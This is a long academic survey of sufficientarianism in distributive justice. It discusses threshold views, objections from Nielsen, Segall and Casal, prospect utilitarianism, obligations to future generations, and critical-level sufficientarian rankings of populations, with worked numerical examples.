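Shields doesn't say which principle should apply there. Pierre-Étienne Vandamme, in *Why not More Equality?*, concludes that Shields has a partial theory of justice, which identifies one kind of injustice without describing a just society as a whole. Vandamme compares this to feminism, which people can combine with different broader theories. He also suggests that Shields may have pragmatic motives, since deprivation is urgent, more people will accept a minimum than full equality, and a principle of sufficiency gives clearer guidance.

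Shields accepts that his view is partial, and thinks a principle of sufficiency could only ever be part of a theory of justice. But he rejects the pragmatic interpretation, pointing out that the most achievable option is probably the status quo, and that this is no argument for it. He also says he believes equality in distributions matters, so his silence about what applies above the threshold doesn't mean he is indifferent to equality.

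### Whether this is still sufficientarianism

Nielsen mainly objects that Shields has given up what was distinctive about the view. He thinks the shift involves two lines, and that a single bending line is a misleading way to draw it. The first line represents our reason to bring people up to the threshold, and the second represents our other moral concerns, such as fairness, which take over when the first reason runs out. Shields then has to say how the two compare below the threshold.

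If they are weighed against each other, fairness could sometimes win. In Nielsen's example, with his figures multiplied by fifty, we might have to help a responsible person at 150 before an irresponsible person at 75. Nielsen thinks this leaves too little of the conviction that securing enough comes first. If the first reason has absolute priority instead, Shields faces the objection he raised against others, which Nielsen illustrates with an example from *Just Enough*. Multiplied by twenty to fit a threshold of 100, the figures are:

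| Outcome | Six people | Value with weights of 10 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Five at 20,000, one at 60 | 105,100 |
| B | All six at 100 | 6,000 |
| C | Four at 100, one at 5,600, one at 80 | 11,300 |

Absolute priority favours B, the only outcome in which everyone has enough. Shields thinks A is best and B is worst, and weights of 10 below the threshold and 1 above it give the same ranking. But B beats C if a unit below the threshold counts more than 275 times as much as a unit above it, and it also beats A if the ratio is more than about 2,490. So Shields doesn't have to choose between absolute priority and a weak concern for sufficiency, though he does need to say how strong the priority is.

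Shields replies that Nielsen's standard would make every theory implausible. If only people who cared about equality above everything else counted as egalitarians, all egalitarians would have to accept levelling down. He also denies that there is any disadvantage, however tiny, whose relief matters more than every other benefit. This is a good defence of using the label broadly, but the label then carries very little information, because someone who weights benefits at 10 below the threshold and 9.9 above it would also be a sufficientarian.

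Nielsen is willing to defend B, and he thinks the numbers are misleading. In Shields's example, people at the threshold pay the top rate of income tax and have secure incomes, good homes, healthcare and good schools for their children. Nielsen asks what it could mean for somebody to have two hundred times as much well-being as they do. A person could have two hundred times as much money, but critics of sufficientarianism rarely use money to measure how well off people are.

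Shields answers that smaller numbers would make the same point, and that it would be odd for numbers to matter below the threshold but not above it. More importantly, the negative thesis implies that huge inequalities would not matter even if they were possible. Denying that they are possible doesn't defend that claim, just as utilitarians can't defend their theory by denying that slavery would maximise utility. Nielsen's doubt still gives us reason to be cautious about our reactions to lives at 20,000, which we can't really imagine. The tax example is a better test because it only requires Ben to be better off than Ann.

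### Timmer's three claims

Timmer proposes to define sufficientarianism without either the negative thesis or the shift thesis. On this definition, sufficientarians make three claims:

- The continuum claim: at least two of the ranges that matter for justice lie on a single continuum, such as levels of income or health.
- The priority claim: we have non-instrumental reasons to prioritise benefits in some ranges over benefits in others.
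- The deficiency claim: the lower a range is on the continuum, the more priority it has.

Rawls gives basic liberties priority over equal opportunity, and equal opportunity priority over the distribution of resources. He therefore accepts the priority claim, but he rejects the continuum claim because these are different goods. Prioritarians can accept the continuum claim but reject the priority claim. Nussbaum counts as a sufficientarian because she gives each capability its own continuum and threshold.

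Timmer argues that prioritarians don't accept the priority claim, even though a weight of 100/x makes every unit below 100 count for more than any unit above it. They don't weight the two ranges differently on non-instrumental grounds, because they care about how well off each person is and give 100 no special role. So whether someone is a sufficientarian depends partly on why they assign the weights they do.

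Shields's wording allows a shift that favours people who already have enough, and the deficiency claim rules this out. For example, a unit could count for 1 below the threshold of 100 and 10 above it, which would still be a discontinuity. Timmer mentions such a "reversed" view and can't see what could justify it. Timmer also holds that the shift thesis implies all three claims, which is true of the shifts Shields has in mind but not of everything his wording allows.

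The definition is still very broad. Temkin, a leading egalitarian, thinks that great suffering or need may have a special urgency, so he may count as a sufficientarian. Timmer accepts this and says that such people give sufficiency a minor role. The disagreement is then about how much priority to give benefits below the threshold and what should happen above it. Timmer argues that the usual objections target particular answers to these questions, not sufficientarianism as such. The general view avoids these objections only because it leaves open how much further benefits matter.

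### Values that can be satisfied

Some sufficientarians make the stronger claim that the good itself is satiable. *Sufficiency and Satiable Values* (Nielsen 2019) presents this as a distinct version of sufficientarianism. Freedom from deprivation is a plausible example, which Timmer also uses. Once you are free from deprivation, being extremely free from it makes no relevant difference. If the good that matters is like this, nobody can be far above the threshold, and there are no further gains to weigh.

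This is harder to believe about well-being as a whole, which is satiable only if every part of it is. Even if health and freedom from deprivation are satiable, someone who has both could still enjoy another good year of life or a new friendship.

*Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory* (Cato and Chung, 2025) is a formal analysis that responds to defences of sufficientarianism by Nielsen and Ben Davies. It connects satiable values with lifeboat cases, in which we can't save everyone, and with continuity, roughly the requirement that very small changes in people's well-being shouldn't make a large difference to how good an outcome is.

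The shift thesis is compatible with continuity. With weights of 10 below the threshold and 1 above it, letting Ann slip from 100 to 99.9 reduces total value by 1 unit, and a gain of just over 1 unit for Ben, who is above the threshold, would make up for it. On the headcount view, the same loss means one fewer person has enough, and under lexical priority no gain for Ben could make up for it.

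## Where the threshold lies and whether it is arbitrary

Critics often object that any threshold of sufficiency is arbitrary. They may have at least four complaints in mind:

- Location: nobody can give a good reason for putting the line at 100 rather than at 90 or 110.
- Vagueness: the line has no exact position, so some people neither clearly have enough nor clearly lack it.
- Abruptness: a tiny change in someone's level, say from 99.9 to 100, has a large moral effect.
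- Groundlessness: no underlying value explains why there should be a line at all.

Some of these complaints can apply to a line when others don't. The voting age is exact but abrupt, and 17 or 19 might do about as well as 18. The boundary between childhood and adulthood is vague, but hardly anyone thinks the difference is groundless.

In *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, Timmer (2021) distinguishes three elements of a threshold: its level, its value, and its rules for allocating benefits between people above and below it. The value is whatever makes reaching the threshold important, either in itself or as a means to something else. The complaints about location and vagueness concern the level, the complaint about groundlessness concerns the value, and the complaint about abruptness depends on the rules.

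### Too low or too high

The threshold's exact location matters partly because low and high thresholds have different problems. As Casal noted, inequalities above a low threshold are hard to ignore, while reaching a high one is less urgent.

If the threshold is a thoroughly flourishing life, set at 100 units, someone at 99 is already very comfortable. But if shortfalls have lexical priority, raising her to 100 matters more than any gain to people above the threshold.

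The main candidates for "enough" run into this dilemma at different points:

| What people need enough for | What determines the line | What someone above it may lack | Urgency just below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic needs | What people need to stay alive and healthy | Education, political rights, enjoyment | High |
| Equal citizenship | What it takes to participate without being dominated | Happiness, freedom from pain | Fairly high |
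| Autonomy | The conditions of free choice | Success in what one chooses | Fairly high |
| Contentment | What it is reasonable to be satisfied with | Relatively little | Often low |

Basic needs give the clearest threshold, at least for food. As Timmer says, a person who eats too little to stay alive has too little, however much anyone else eats. The threshold for medical needs is less clear, because new treatments can keep adding to what people need.

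The citizenship standard is higher, and there is a good reason for it, since people below it can be exploited or shut out of politics. But a woman in constant pain may still vote, argue in public and stand up to her employer. This isn't necessarily an objection to a theory of what citizens owe one another as citizens, but it makes the standard a poor measure of how well her life is going. Autonomy is a poor measure too, since people can freely choose lives that go badly. Contentment covers much more of what matters in a life, but people just below that threshold may have only mild complaints.

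So the standards that are most plausibly urgent to meet leave out a lot of what makes lives good. This is a serious problem for someone who wants a single threshold to mark both where help is most urgent and where distribution stops mattering.

### Several thresholds

Benbaji and Huseby use different thresholds for these different purposes. Huseby's are survival and contentment. Timmer calls such views "vertical" because they place several thresholds on one scale. "Horizontal" views have a separate threshold for each of several goods, as Nussbaum's does for capabilities.

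Setting two thresholds eases the dilemma, but both then need defending, and they can conflict. In Chung's version of Frankfurt's example, forty units can keep eight people alive, which gets the most people over the survival threshold, or give six people enough to be content, which gets the most people over the contentment threshold. Timmer notes that a view with several headcount principles needs a further rule for such cases.

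Huseby gives strong priority to people below the survival line. For people between that line and the contentment line, he proposes "a constrained and inverse form of prioritarianism", in a passage that Cato and Chung quote. If "inverse" means favouring people who are closer to contentment, he has to defend a milder version of the inverted priority that critics dislike in the headcount view.

Adding more thresholds would make each one less abrupt, but each would also matter less. If prioritarianism is just a series of many small shifts, as Arrhenius suggested, a view with enough thresholds would become prioritarianism.

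Another option is to add an upper limit. Limitarians, such as the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, hold that nobody should have more than a certain amount of wealth. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* argues that sufficientarians have very good reasons to accept an upper limit, and that limitarians have very good reasons to accept a minimum. An upper limit would narrow the gap between people who barely have enough and the super-rich, and so make a low minimum easier to accept.

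Limitarians want to cap wealth, but hardly anyone thinks a person's life could go too well. Robeyns defends the cap partly on the grounds that some people's basic needs are unmet. That argument would no longer apply in a future where everyone had enough, though others, such as the danger of rich people buying political power, might still hold.

### Living with a vague line

A vague threshold is often harmless. Timmer points out that after the December 2004 tsunami, many people in Indonesia, Sri Lanka, India and Thailand lacked food, housing and healthcare by any reasonable standard. Nobody had to settle the exact threshold before helping them. For unclear cases, Timmer suggests we could treat people as if they were below the threshold, put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks they are above it, or leave the decision to officials.

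How much a misplaced threshold matters depends on how much priority it gives to people below it. Suppose people below 80 clearly lack enough, people above 120 clearly have enough, and Grace is at 95. If benefits below the threshold count ten times as much as benefits above it, we might misjudge Grace's claim by a factor of ten. Under lexical priority, her claim either outweighs every benefit to people who have enough or can't outweigh even the smallest shortfall, depending on which side of the threshold we place her.

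We could instead let marginal weight fall steadily from 10 at a level of 80 to 1 at a level of 120. This reflects the threshold's vagueness and removes the sudden drop. But between 80 and 120, where the threshold was supposed to make a difference, the view works just like prioritarianism.

Sufficientarians can also reply that prioritarian weights are just as hard to choose. This is true, and the earlier choice between Ann and Ben depended on exactly how fast marginal weight fell. So prioritarians can't fairly complain about the threshold's location. But their mistakes tend to do less damage. A curve that is slightly too steep makes everyone's claims slightly wrong, whereas if the right threshold is 105 and we put it at 100, under lexical priority somebody at 102 loses an absolute claim to come before the better off.

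### Why have a line at all?

A better defence of a threshold's location is that the reason for having a threshold also determines where it is. Timmer argues that if we care about people being well nourished, the threshold is where they have enough food for that, and extra food makes no difference. This explains both why there is a threshold and where it lies, but only if there is a reason of this kind.

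Thresholds of money or medicine are easy to explain, but the explanation may not help sufficientarians. *The Prospects for 'Prospect Utilitarianism'* (Davies 2022) notes, following Shields, that such a threshold is only a means to something more fundamental, which might be equality or the greatest total utility.

Segall argues in *What is the Point of Sufficiency?* that no value could support a threshold of well-being. He considers only how good outcomes are, not what people owe one another. He argues against both the view that benefits matter more if they lift someone over the threshold and the view that any benefit below it outweighs any benefit above it.

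Segall first asks whom these priorities are good for. In an example he takes from the philosopher Paul Weirich, a spoonful of caviar would bring equal utility to a hungry homeless person and a wealthy caviar lover. Sufficientarians would give it to the homeless person, but they cannot justify this by saying that person would gain more. They also cannot appeal to the good of the group, because they prefer two people at 105 and 110 to two people at 95 and 125, although the second pair has more total well-being. (These are Segall's figures multiplied by five to fit a threshold of 100.)

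He then imagines a choice on behalf of one person, Bob, who is equally likely to be at 95 or at 105. One treatment works only if he is at 95 and would raise him to 105. The other works only if he is at 105 and would raise him to 150. We have to choose before we find out:

| | If Bob is at 95 | If Bob is at 105 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First treatment | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Second treatment | 95 | 150 | 122.5 |

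The second treatment seems to be in Bob's interest unless he is very averse to risk. But if any benefit below the threshold outweighs any benefit above it, we have to choose the first, even though it seems worse for Bob and affects nobody else.

Sufficientarians could say that their principle applies only to conflicts between people. Segall finds this plausible for duties, but not for a theory of value. If the threshold makes outcomes better for reasons that have nothing to do with anyone's interests, it would be odd for those reasons to disappear when only one person is involved.

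Segall concludes that the threshold needs an impersonal value to justify it, one that can make an outcome better without making it better for anyone. Egalitarians can appeal to fairness, and prioritarians to the extra value of benefiting people who are worse off. Segall looks for an equivalent for sufficientarians and rejects virtue, desert, autonomy, priority and fairness. Priority gives extra weight to the worse off but doesn't single out a level. Fairness would help only if sufficientarians could explain why fairness stops mattering at the threshold, which is what they were trying to explain.

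Segall thinks the value of ending poverty must come from something more fundamental. This seems somewhat unfair to sufficientarians, since someone could say the same about priority. He lets prioritarians treat the extra value of helping the worse off as basic, so it isn't clear why sufficientarians can't treat the badness of deprivation as basic too.

Still, sufficientarians, unlike prioritarians, have to explain what is special about a particular level. Their best answer is a satiable reason, such as the one Shields finds in autonomy. Segall says his argument doesn't threaten views that are only about capabilities, but that we can't use such views to judge how good an outcome is overall. So the thresholds that are easiest to explain may be the wrong ones for judging a whole future.

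### Chung's alternative without a jump

Chung thinks he can keep what is attractive about sufficiency without any abrupt change. Under his theory, prospect utilitarianism, we should maximise total utility, but he makes an unusual assumption about how utility depends on resources, based on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. They found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that people feel the loss of a sum of money more strongly than a gain of the same sum.

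Chung's reference point is the amount of resources a person needs to function adequately as a normal human being. This amount varies from person to person, and each person's utility is 0 at their own reference point. Each additional unit of resources adds more utility than the one before until the person reaches that point, and less after it. The utility curve is also steeper below the point than above it.

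A simple function with this shape (not Chung's own) gives a person a utility of √d if she has d units more than she needs, and −2√d if she is d units short. In Frankfurt's example, if each of the ten people gets four units, everyone is one unit short and total utility is −20. If eight people get five each and two get nothing, the total is about −8.9. So we should save the eight, without needing a special rule for emergencies.

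But people can survive without functioning adequately. Suppose five units are only enough to survive, and people need between 6 and 12 units to function adequately, the amounts Chung assigned to contentment when he criticised Frankfurt. With the same function, the total is about −26 if we fully satisfy the six people with the smallest needs and about −37 if we give five units to each of the first eight. So prospect utilitarianism favours the first option, which lets two more people die. Chung found this result hard to justify in Frankfurt's theory. It doesn't depend on the choice of function, because the theory, according to Cato and Chung, always maximises the number of people who have enough.

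Davies has a similar objection. Suppose we can help either Josiah or Kate, but neither would reach adequate functioning even with help. Josiah is moderately far from it and would get much closer. Kate will die without help, and with help she would only reach Josiah's current position. Prospect utilitarianism favours Josiah, because resources produce more utility closer to the threshold.

Davies also doubts that prospect theory supports Chung's threshold. Kahneman and Tversky say that the same wealth can be abject poverty for one person and great riches for another, depending on what each has now. Someone who needs $60,000 to buy a house may have an especially steep utility curve near that amount. If some people's reference point is a life of luxury, Chung's theory could favour them over people who are much worse off.

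### Lifeboats and measurement errors

Chung claims that his theory does better than sufficientarianism in lifeboat cases such as Frankfurt's. In his view, sufficientarians like Crisp, who favour the worse off below the threshold, are committed to dividing the forty units equally, so that all ten people die. Davies replies that sufficientarians care about benefits, not resources, and that Crisp explicitly takes the size of benefits into account. Eight people survive if we divide the food unequally, while nobody gains much from four units.

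Cato and Chung answer with a proof that prioritarian weighting favours an equal division of any fixed total. But only the amount of food is fixed here, and ten people who are about to die have far less well-being between them than eight survivors do. The proof therefore doesn't show that a prioritarian about well-being would let everyone die, and Davies seems to be right about this. Cato isn't sure that saving some people is always right, and thinks it may be acceptable to split ten units equally between two people who each need all ten.

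Cato and Chung also construct a sufficientarian formula meant to favour saving the eight. Each person below the threshold gets a negative score, g(x) − g(α), where x is what the person has, α is a number at least as high as the threshold, and g is an increasing function. People at or above the threshold score 0. In the simplest case, g(x) = x. If the threshold is 5 and α is 10, the equal division scores 10 × (4 − 10) = −60 and saving eight scores 2 × (0 − 10) = −20, so saving eight ranks higher. But a person's score then jumps from about −5 to 0 when she reaches the threshold. If α is 5, there is no jump, but both options score −10.

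Cato and Chung object to such jumps because we can't measure well-being accurately. Suppose a million people are all at about 100. On the headcount view, an error of 0.2 units could change whether we count all of them or none of them as having enough.

Davies responds that two outcomes may have almost the same well-being but differ greatly in something else that matters, such as autonomy. Cato and Chung point out that this is an objection to caring only about well-being, not to continuity. On a headcount view about autonomy, value still jumps when someone's autonomy reaches the threshold. They also argue that a satiable value needn't involve a jump, since a person's autonomy could rise steadily with her resources and then level off.

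Cato and Chung are right about the logic, but it also helps sufficientarians whose thresholds involve no jump. They concede in a footnote that some sufficientarian theories, including Benbaji's, are continuous, so the complaint about abruptness doesn't apply to every threshold.

Timmer defends a limited jump in value at the threshold. He argues that if having enough is valuable in itself, reaching the threshold must be good in some way, though this good needn't outweigh everything else. With his figures multiplied by ten, he allows a sufficientarian to prefer two people at 100 and 70 to two people at 90 and 80, but not to prefer 100 and 10 to 90 and 80. Adding up the units, with a bonus of 15 for each person who has enough, would give this ranking. A small measurement error could then distort each person's contribution to the total by at most slightly more than 15 units.

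Prospect utilitarianism has thresholds in resources, not in well-being, and it ranks distributions of resources only by the total utility people get from them. On Chung's theory more utility is always better, so we can't use it to determine when people in a future society have enough well-being.

### Enough by whose standards?

Timmer distinguishes absolute thresholds, which don't depend on how much other people have, from relative ones, which do. In judging a distant future, there is also the possibility that "enough" depends on how good people's lives could be. Suppose the best life anyone could have at that time is at 20,000. Whether everyone has enough would then depend heavily on which kind of threshold we use:

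| Threshold | Everyone at 10 | Everyone at 9,000 | Most at 9,000, some at 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 100 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Half the median level | Yes | Yes | No |
| Half the best possible level | No | No | No |

If we set the threshold by our own standards, a rich future could easily meet it. But so could a future in which everyone is barely above it, even if much better lives are possible. People in a very poor society might have thought that reliable harvests and children who survived were enough, and we would now consider that far too little. Our own standards may look just as modest to people who know how much better life can be.

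A threshold based on what others have is worse for this purpose. Everyone could count as having enough when all were equally miserable, while people at 4,000 would fall short because their neighbours were at 9,000. In one of Timmer's examples of a relative threshold, everyone in the bottom percentile of incomes counts as poor, so somebody will always be poor, however rich the society.

Comparisons with others make more sense when other people's circumstances affect what someone can do. Someone who can't read may manage well in a society with little writing but be excluded from public life in a modern one. A threshold of equal citizenship can therefore stay the same while people need more education to reach it. But this is no reason to raise the standard for being free from hunger or severe pain.

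If the threshold rises with what is possible, the test becomes much more demanding. Suppose a discovery raises the best possible level from 20,000 to 40,000. People at 12,000 had enough before the discovery and now lack it, though nothing in their lives has got worse. Their new shortfall also does not seem urgent in the way hunger is.

Setting the threshold relative to the best possible level of well-being also makes it true by definition that a future in which everyone has enough is fairly close to the best. If "enough" means at least half of the best possible level, that future must contain at least half as much well-being as the best one with the same number of people. A fixed threshold doesn't guarantee this, so we would have to find out how much better things could be.

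## Future people and the size of the population

Sufficiency has been most popular as an account of what we owe to future generations. Sustainable development, in its best-known definition, meets present needs and leaves future generations able to meet theirs. That definition comes from the 1987 report of a UN commission chaired by the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland.

Casal (2024), in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, attributes part of this popularity to the problems rival principles face over long periods. Many arguments against inequality appeal to domination, exploitation and crime, which inequality between distant generations is less likely to cause. We can't calculate an equal share of the Earth's resources without knowing how many people will ever live. If future people may outnumber us by over a billion to one, utilitarianism and prioritarianism could require enormous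 sacrifices from us. Leaving future people enough is a simpler requirement and seems less demanding.

### Harming people who would not otherwise exist

In *Enough for the Future*, Meyer and Roser (2009) think prioritarianism is plausible among people who live at the same time, but that justice between generations requires sufficiency. Their argument starts from the non-identity problem.

Suppose we can either conserve natural resources or use them up. Our choice will affect who has children with whom, and when, so within a couple of centuries entirely different people will exist depending on what we choose. If we conserve, they will have a welfare level of 300, and if we don't, a different set of people will be at 90. Harming someone normally means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, but the people at 90 would otherwise never have existed. If their lives are worth living,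 it is hard to see what they could complain about, even though we would normally say that using up the resources harms future people.

Meyer and Roser answer that an action also harms someone if it causes their life to fall below a threshold, whatever would have happened otherwise. If the threshold is 100, using up the resources harms the people at 90, because we have caused them to be worse off than they are entitled to be. Meyer and Roser keep the ordinary notion of harm for cases in which the same person would have existed either way.

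This accounts for only part of the common view. Suppose a third policy uses up the resources more slowly and leads to a third set of people, with a well-being level of 150. None of them is below the threshold and none would otherwise have existed, so the policy harms nobody in either sense, although conservation would have led to people who were twice as well off.

Meyer and Roser accept results of this kind. In one of their examples, a woman has a disease that would give any child she conceived now a slight handicap. After three months of treatment, she could conceive a different, healthy child. If the first child's life would be above the threshold, she doesn't owe it to that child to wait. Any obligation to wait would have to come from other people's interests or her own.

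The threshold notion also oddly implies that we harm a person by creating her at 90, below the threshold of 100, even if she loves her life and we could not have given her a better one. If 100 stands for a thoroughly flourishing life, most parents in history have harmed their children by having them. A lower threshold avoids this, but then fewer of the policies that would leave future people with a depleted planet count as harmful.

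### Setting the threshold at enough

An egalitarian or a prioritarian could also use a threshold notion of harm, so Meyer and Roser have to show that the threshold should be set at having enough. They do this mainly by rejecting the alternatives.

If we set the threshold at the average level of future people's contemporaries, a policy that left everyone equally miserable would count as harming nobody. If we set it at our own level, and that level were 60, we would have no duty to save so that later generations could reach 100.

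We could also say that future people should be as well off as prioritarianism requires. Meyer and Roser think this would be unreasonably demanding, because there are so many future people. Suppose Ann is at 120, and taking 50 units from her would give a thousandth of a unit to each of a billion future people who are at 500. If the marginal weight of well-being at level x is 100/x, Ann's loss counts for about 54 and the future gains count for about 200,000. Meyer and Roser acknowledge that sufficientarians who allow trade-offs across the threshold can face the same problem. They therefore adopt what they call strong sufficientarianism, which gives people below the threshold lexical priority.

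Lexical priority puts Ann's claims ahead of those of people at 500, but not ahead of those of people at 99. Meyer and Roser hold that below the threshold, too, benefits matter more when more people receive them. If the billion future people are at 99 and we measure the badness of a shortfall by its square, their tiny gains together count more than two thousand times as much as Ann's fall to 70. Meyer and Roser would presumably call this demand unreasonable as well, but their principle doesn't rule it out. Widerquist's argument that a minimum becomes a maximum also gets stronger, because some people in every future generation will probably be ill or have accidents. There will then nearly always be something more we could save for, so sufficiency may be much more demanding than its popularity suggests.

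Meyer and Roser also give practical reasons for preferring sufficiency. Future people's well-being will depend on technologies we can't foresee and ways of life they should choose for themselves, but we can estimate their basic needs fairly reliably. Greater equality can reduce envy and strengthen solidarity within a society, but not between people who will never meet. Enforcing equality across generations would also very likely require a powerful world state, which few of us would want to live in.

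These reasons favour a low threshold, such as basic needs. Predicting what will make people content in two hundred years would be almost as hard as predicting how equal they will be.

### Casal's objections

Casal accepts that we should make sure future people have enough. She objects to what she calls Conservative Sufficiency, which adds the negative thesis, because of what it implies about distribution, reproduction and conservation.

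Sufficientarianism allows each generation to be worse off than the last, as long as everyone has enough. If the threshold is 100, one generation could be at 1,000, the next at 500, and later ones at 250 and 110. The first generation could even take all the resources that later generations could have used to rise above the threshold. Casal finds this harder to accept than indifference to inequality among contemporaries, because so many more people are involved.

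The view also gives unclear guidance until we know how many people there will be. If the population keeps growing, it eventually becomes impossible to leave enough. If it keeps shrinking, we can destroy much of the planet and still leave enough for the few who remain. Even with a stable population, future people might have enough but live like astronauts, with pills for food and no birds. Casal notes that human extinction would also avoid a future of deprived people.

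Casal's example of the problem with conservation is Brundtland's defense of Norwegian whaling on the grounds that enough whales would survive. Casal replies that this leaves out the whales' own interests, any value they have apart from their usefulness to us, and future people's interest in a world with whales, even if those people could meet their needs without them.

Casal's alternative, Conservationist Sufficiency, holds that once everyone has enough, we lose our main excuse for damaging the environment further. She also changes the duty to leave enough into a duty to leave "enough for enough others", so that a large enough population can continue what is valuable about humanity. She doesn't conclude that the population should grow without limit, because every extra birth risks adding another person who lacks enough.

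Defenders of the simpler view could reply that nature is replaceable, so it doesn't matter if future people have fewer forests as long as they have better technology. Casal answers that animals are not mere tools, and that turning wild land into car parks usually rules out other uses permanently.

Meyer and Roser can reply differently, because they claim only to describe what justice requires. They say that duties of justice can't explain why we want there to be future people at all, or why we want them to live well above the threshold, and that we may have further duties. The astronauts and the possibility of extinction are therefore objections to the view that only sufficiency matters.

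The case of the declining generations seems harder, because the people at 110 do exist and could complain about their ancestors. But if their ancestors had saved more, different people would have existed, so on Meyer and Roser's account the decline harms none of them. To object to the decline, Casal needs a reason that doesn't depend on anyone being made worse off, such as that it would have been better if happier people had lived in the later generations.

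### A future with nobody in it

The problem of extinction is worse if we use sufficiency to rank outcomes. If only shortfalls count, a future with no people gets a perfect score, because its total shortfall is zero. With a threshold of 100, ten billion people at 10,000 would score no better. Adding one person at 99 would raise the total shortfall to 1, so this population would rank below an empty future. The ranking would be the same if we squared the shortfalls or counted the people who lack enough.

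The headcount view avoids this result, because on that view ten billion people with enough are better than no people. Having the most people above the threshold guarantees having the fewest below it only if the population size is fixed. When the size can vary, the headcount view goes wrong in the opposite direction by preferring ten billion and one people at 100, together with a trillion people in misery, to ten billion people at 10,000.

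We could instead maximise the proportion of people who have enough. But if 100 is enough and 99 is not, a future with only one person, at 100, would be better than a future with ten billion people at 10,000 and one at 99. An empty future would have no score, since we can't divide by zero.

Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, find a similar problem for theories of justice. If justice is only the absence of injustice, a duty to prevent injustice seems to give us a reason to hasten human extinction. They think many people would reject this implication even if other considerations outweighed the duty. If we should instead promote as much justice as possible, we might have to create more people, although we don't usually think a country is more just because it is larger. Schmidt and Barrett conclude that we need a "population ethics of justice".

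It doesn't help to let benefits above the threshold break ties, because a shortfall of 1 doesn't tie with a shortfall of 0. There are at least three additions that would work:

- Good lives could outweigh shortfalls. If we measure from the threshold and give units below it a weight of 10 and units above it a weight of 1, the person at 99 counts for −10 and each person at 10,000 counts for 9,900.
- A separate principle could require that enough people exist, as Casal's does, and take precedence over small shortfalls.
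- Sufficiency could apply only to what we owe people who will exist, and a different principle could tell us how good the future is.

The first gives up lexical priority. The second requires specifying how many people are enough, and Casal leaves open whether extinction would be better than a future in which everyone permanently lacks enough. The third fits Meyer and Roser's theory best, but it means that sufficiency isn't a measure of how good a future is.

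### Critical-level sufficientarianism

The economists Walter Bossert, Susumu Cato and Kohei Kamaga have developed a precise way of ranking populations of different sizes. They combine a sufficiency threshold with a critical level, the level of well-being at which adding a person makes the outcome neither better nor worse. The critical level comes from a form of utilitarianism that Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed in 1984, which subtracts this fixed level from each person's well-being and adds up the results.

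Kamaga, Cato and Bossert (2021), in *Critical‐level Sufficientarianism*, measure each person's gain or loss from the threshold, so the threshold is also the critical level. The more general theory in Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, lets the two differ. It gives each outcome two scores:

- B = the sum of g(x) − δ_L over everyone below the threshold
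- A = the sum of g(x) − δ_H over everyone at or above it

Here x is a person's level, and the function g rises with x. Below the threshold, g rises more and more slowly, which gives priority to the worse off. The constant δ_H is the value of g at the critical level, and δ_L is high enough that anyone below the threshold makes B negative. The outcome with the higher B is better. If two outcomes have the same B, the one with the higher A is better.

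In a simple version with a threshold of 100, each person below it adds minus the square of their shortfall to B, and each person at or above it adds x − c to A, where c is the critical level. We can use this to compare three small populations:

| Population | B | A if c is 100 | A if c is 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people at 200 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Five people at 145 | 0 | 225 | −25 |
| Three people at 10,000 and one at 99 | −1 | 29,700 | 29,550 |

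If c is 100, the five people at 145 come first and the two at 200 come second. If c is 150, these two swap places. The third population always comes last, however high its value of A.

So gains above the threshold count only as a tie-breaker, but the tie-breaker decides between any outcomes in which nobody falls short. If everyone has enough and the population is fixed, the simple version maximises total well-being. Bossert and colleagues point out that when there is enough for everyone, their theory recommends the same distributions as utilitarianism with a floor, which is close to the rule that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose.

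### What the axioms require

Bossert and colleagues prove that a ranking satisfies ten axioms if and only if it has the form above, with a critical level at least as high as the threshold. In words, the axioms are:

- Absolute priority: how things stand below the threshold decides the ranking, and how they stand at or above it matters only in a tie.
- Anonymity: it doesn't matter which person is at which level.
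- Strong Pareto: with the same people, an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.
- Existence independence: people who exist at the same levels in both outcomes don't affect the ranking.
- Continuity, once for people below the threshold and once for people at or above it: within each group, tiny changes in well-being don't suddenly reverse a strict ranking.
- Existence of a critical level: for at least one population, there is a level at which adding a person is neutral.
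- Expansion independence: we can compare two groups of different sizes below the threshold by adding people at suitable levels until the groups are equally large.
- Two transfer principles: moving well-being from a better-off to a worse-off person is an improvement if both are below the threshold, and at least makes things no worse if both stay at or above it.

To see why the critical level can't be below the threshold, suppose it were 80. If one person is at 50, adding someone at 80 is neutral, so adding someone at 90 is an improvement. Now compare three people at 50, 90 and 120 with the same three people at 50, 110 and 120. Below the threshold, the first outcome has people at 50 and 90, and the second has only the person at 50. Since adding the person at 90 is an improvement, absolute priority implies that the first outcome is better overall. But the outcomes differ only in that one person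 is at 90 in the first and at 110 in the second, so strong Pareto implies that the second is better. The two axioms are consistent only if adding a person below the threshold never improves things.

The general theory also allows a fixed penalty for each person who lacks enough, on top of the penalty for their shortfall. As the fixed penalty grows, the number of people below the threshold comes to matter most, which Bossert and colleagues present as the limiting case of Frankfurt's view. But the fixed penalty can make a transfer to a worse-off person bad. Suppose the threshold is 100, and one person is at 100 and another at 80. Moving five units to the second person reduces the sum of squared shortfalls from 400 to 250. With a fixed penalty of 1,000 per person, however, the total badness rises from 1,400 to 2,250, because two people now lack enough. Adding an eleventh axiom, under which such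 transfers are improvements, rules out the fixed penalty.

### Large populations and bad lives

Critical levels are meant to help with what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If we maximise total well-being, then for any population of people with excellent lives there is a better, much larger population in which everyone's life is barely worth living. Critical-level sufficientarianism avoids this when the threshold is 100 and lives barely worth living are close to 0, because everyone in the larger population has less than enough.

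It then implies what Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people whose lives are worse than nothing than to add people whose lives are worth living. On the simple version, one extra person at −10 adds 12,100 to the sum of squared shortfalls, while 122 extra people at 90 add 12,200, so it would be better to add the one miserable person.

Bossert and colleagues show that their theory can avoid both conclusions, but only if the threshold is at 0, the level of a life no better or worse than one without any experiences, and the critical level is above 0. This improves on critical-level utilitarianism, which can't avoid both, but setting the threshold at 0 is a serious drawback. Anyone whose life was no worse than one without any experiences would then have enough, and hardly any sufficientarian sets the threshold that low.

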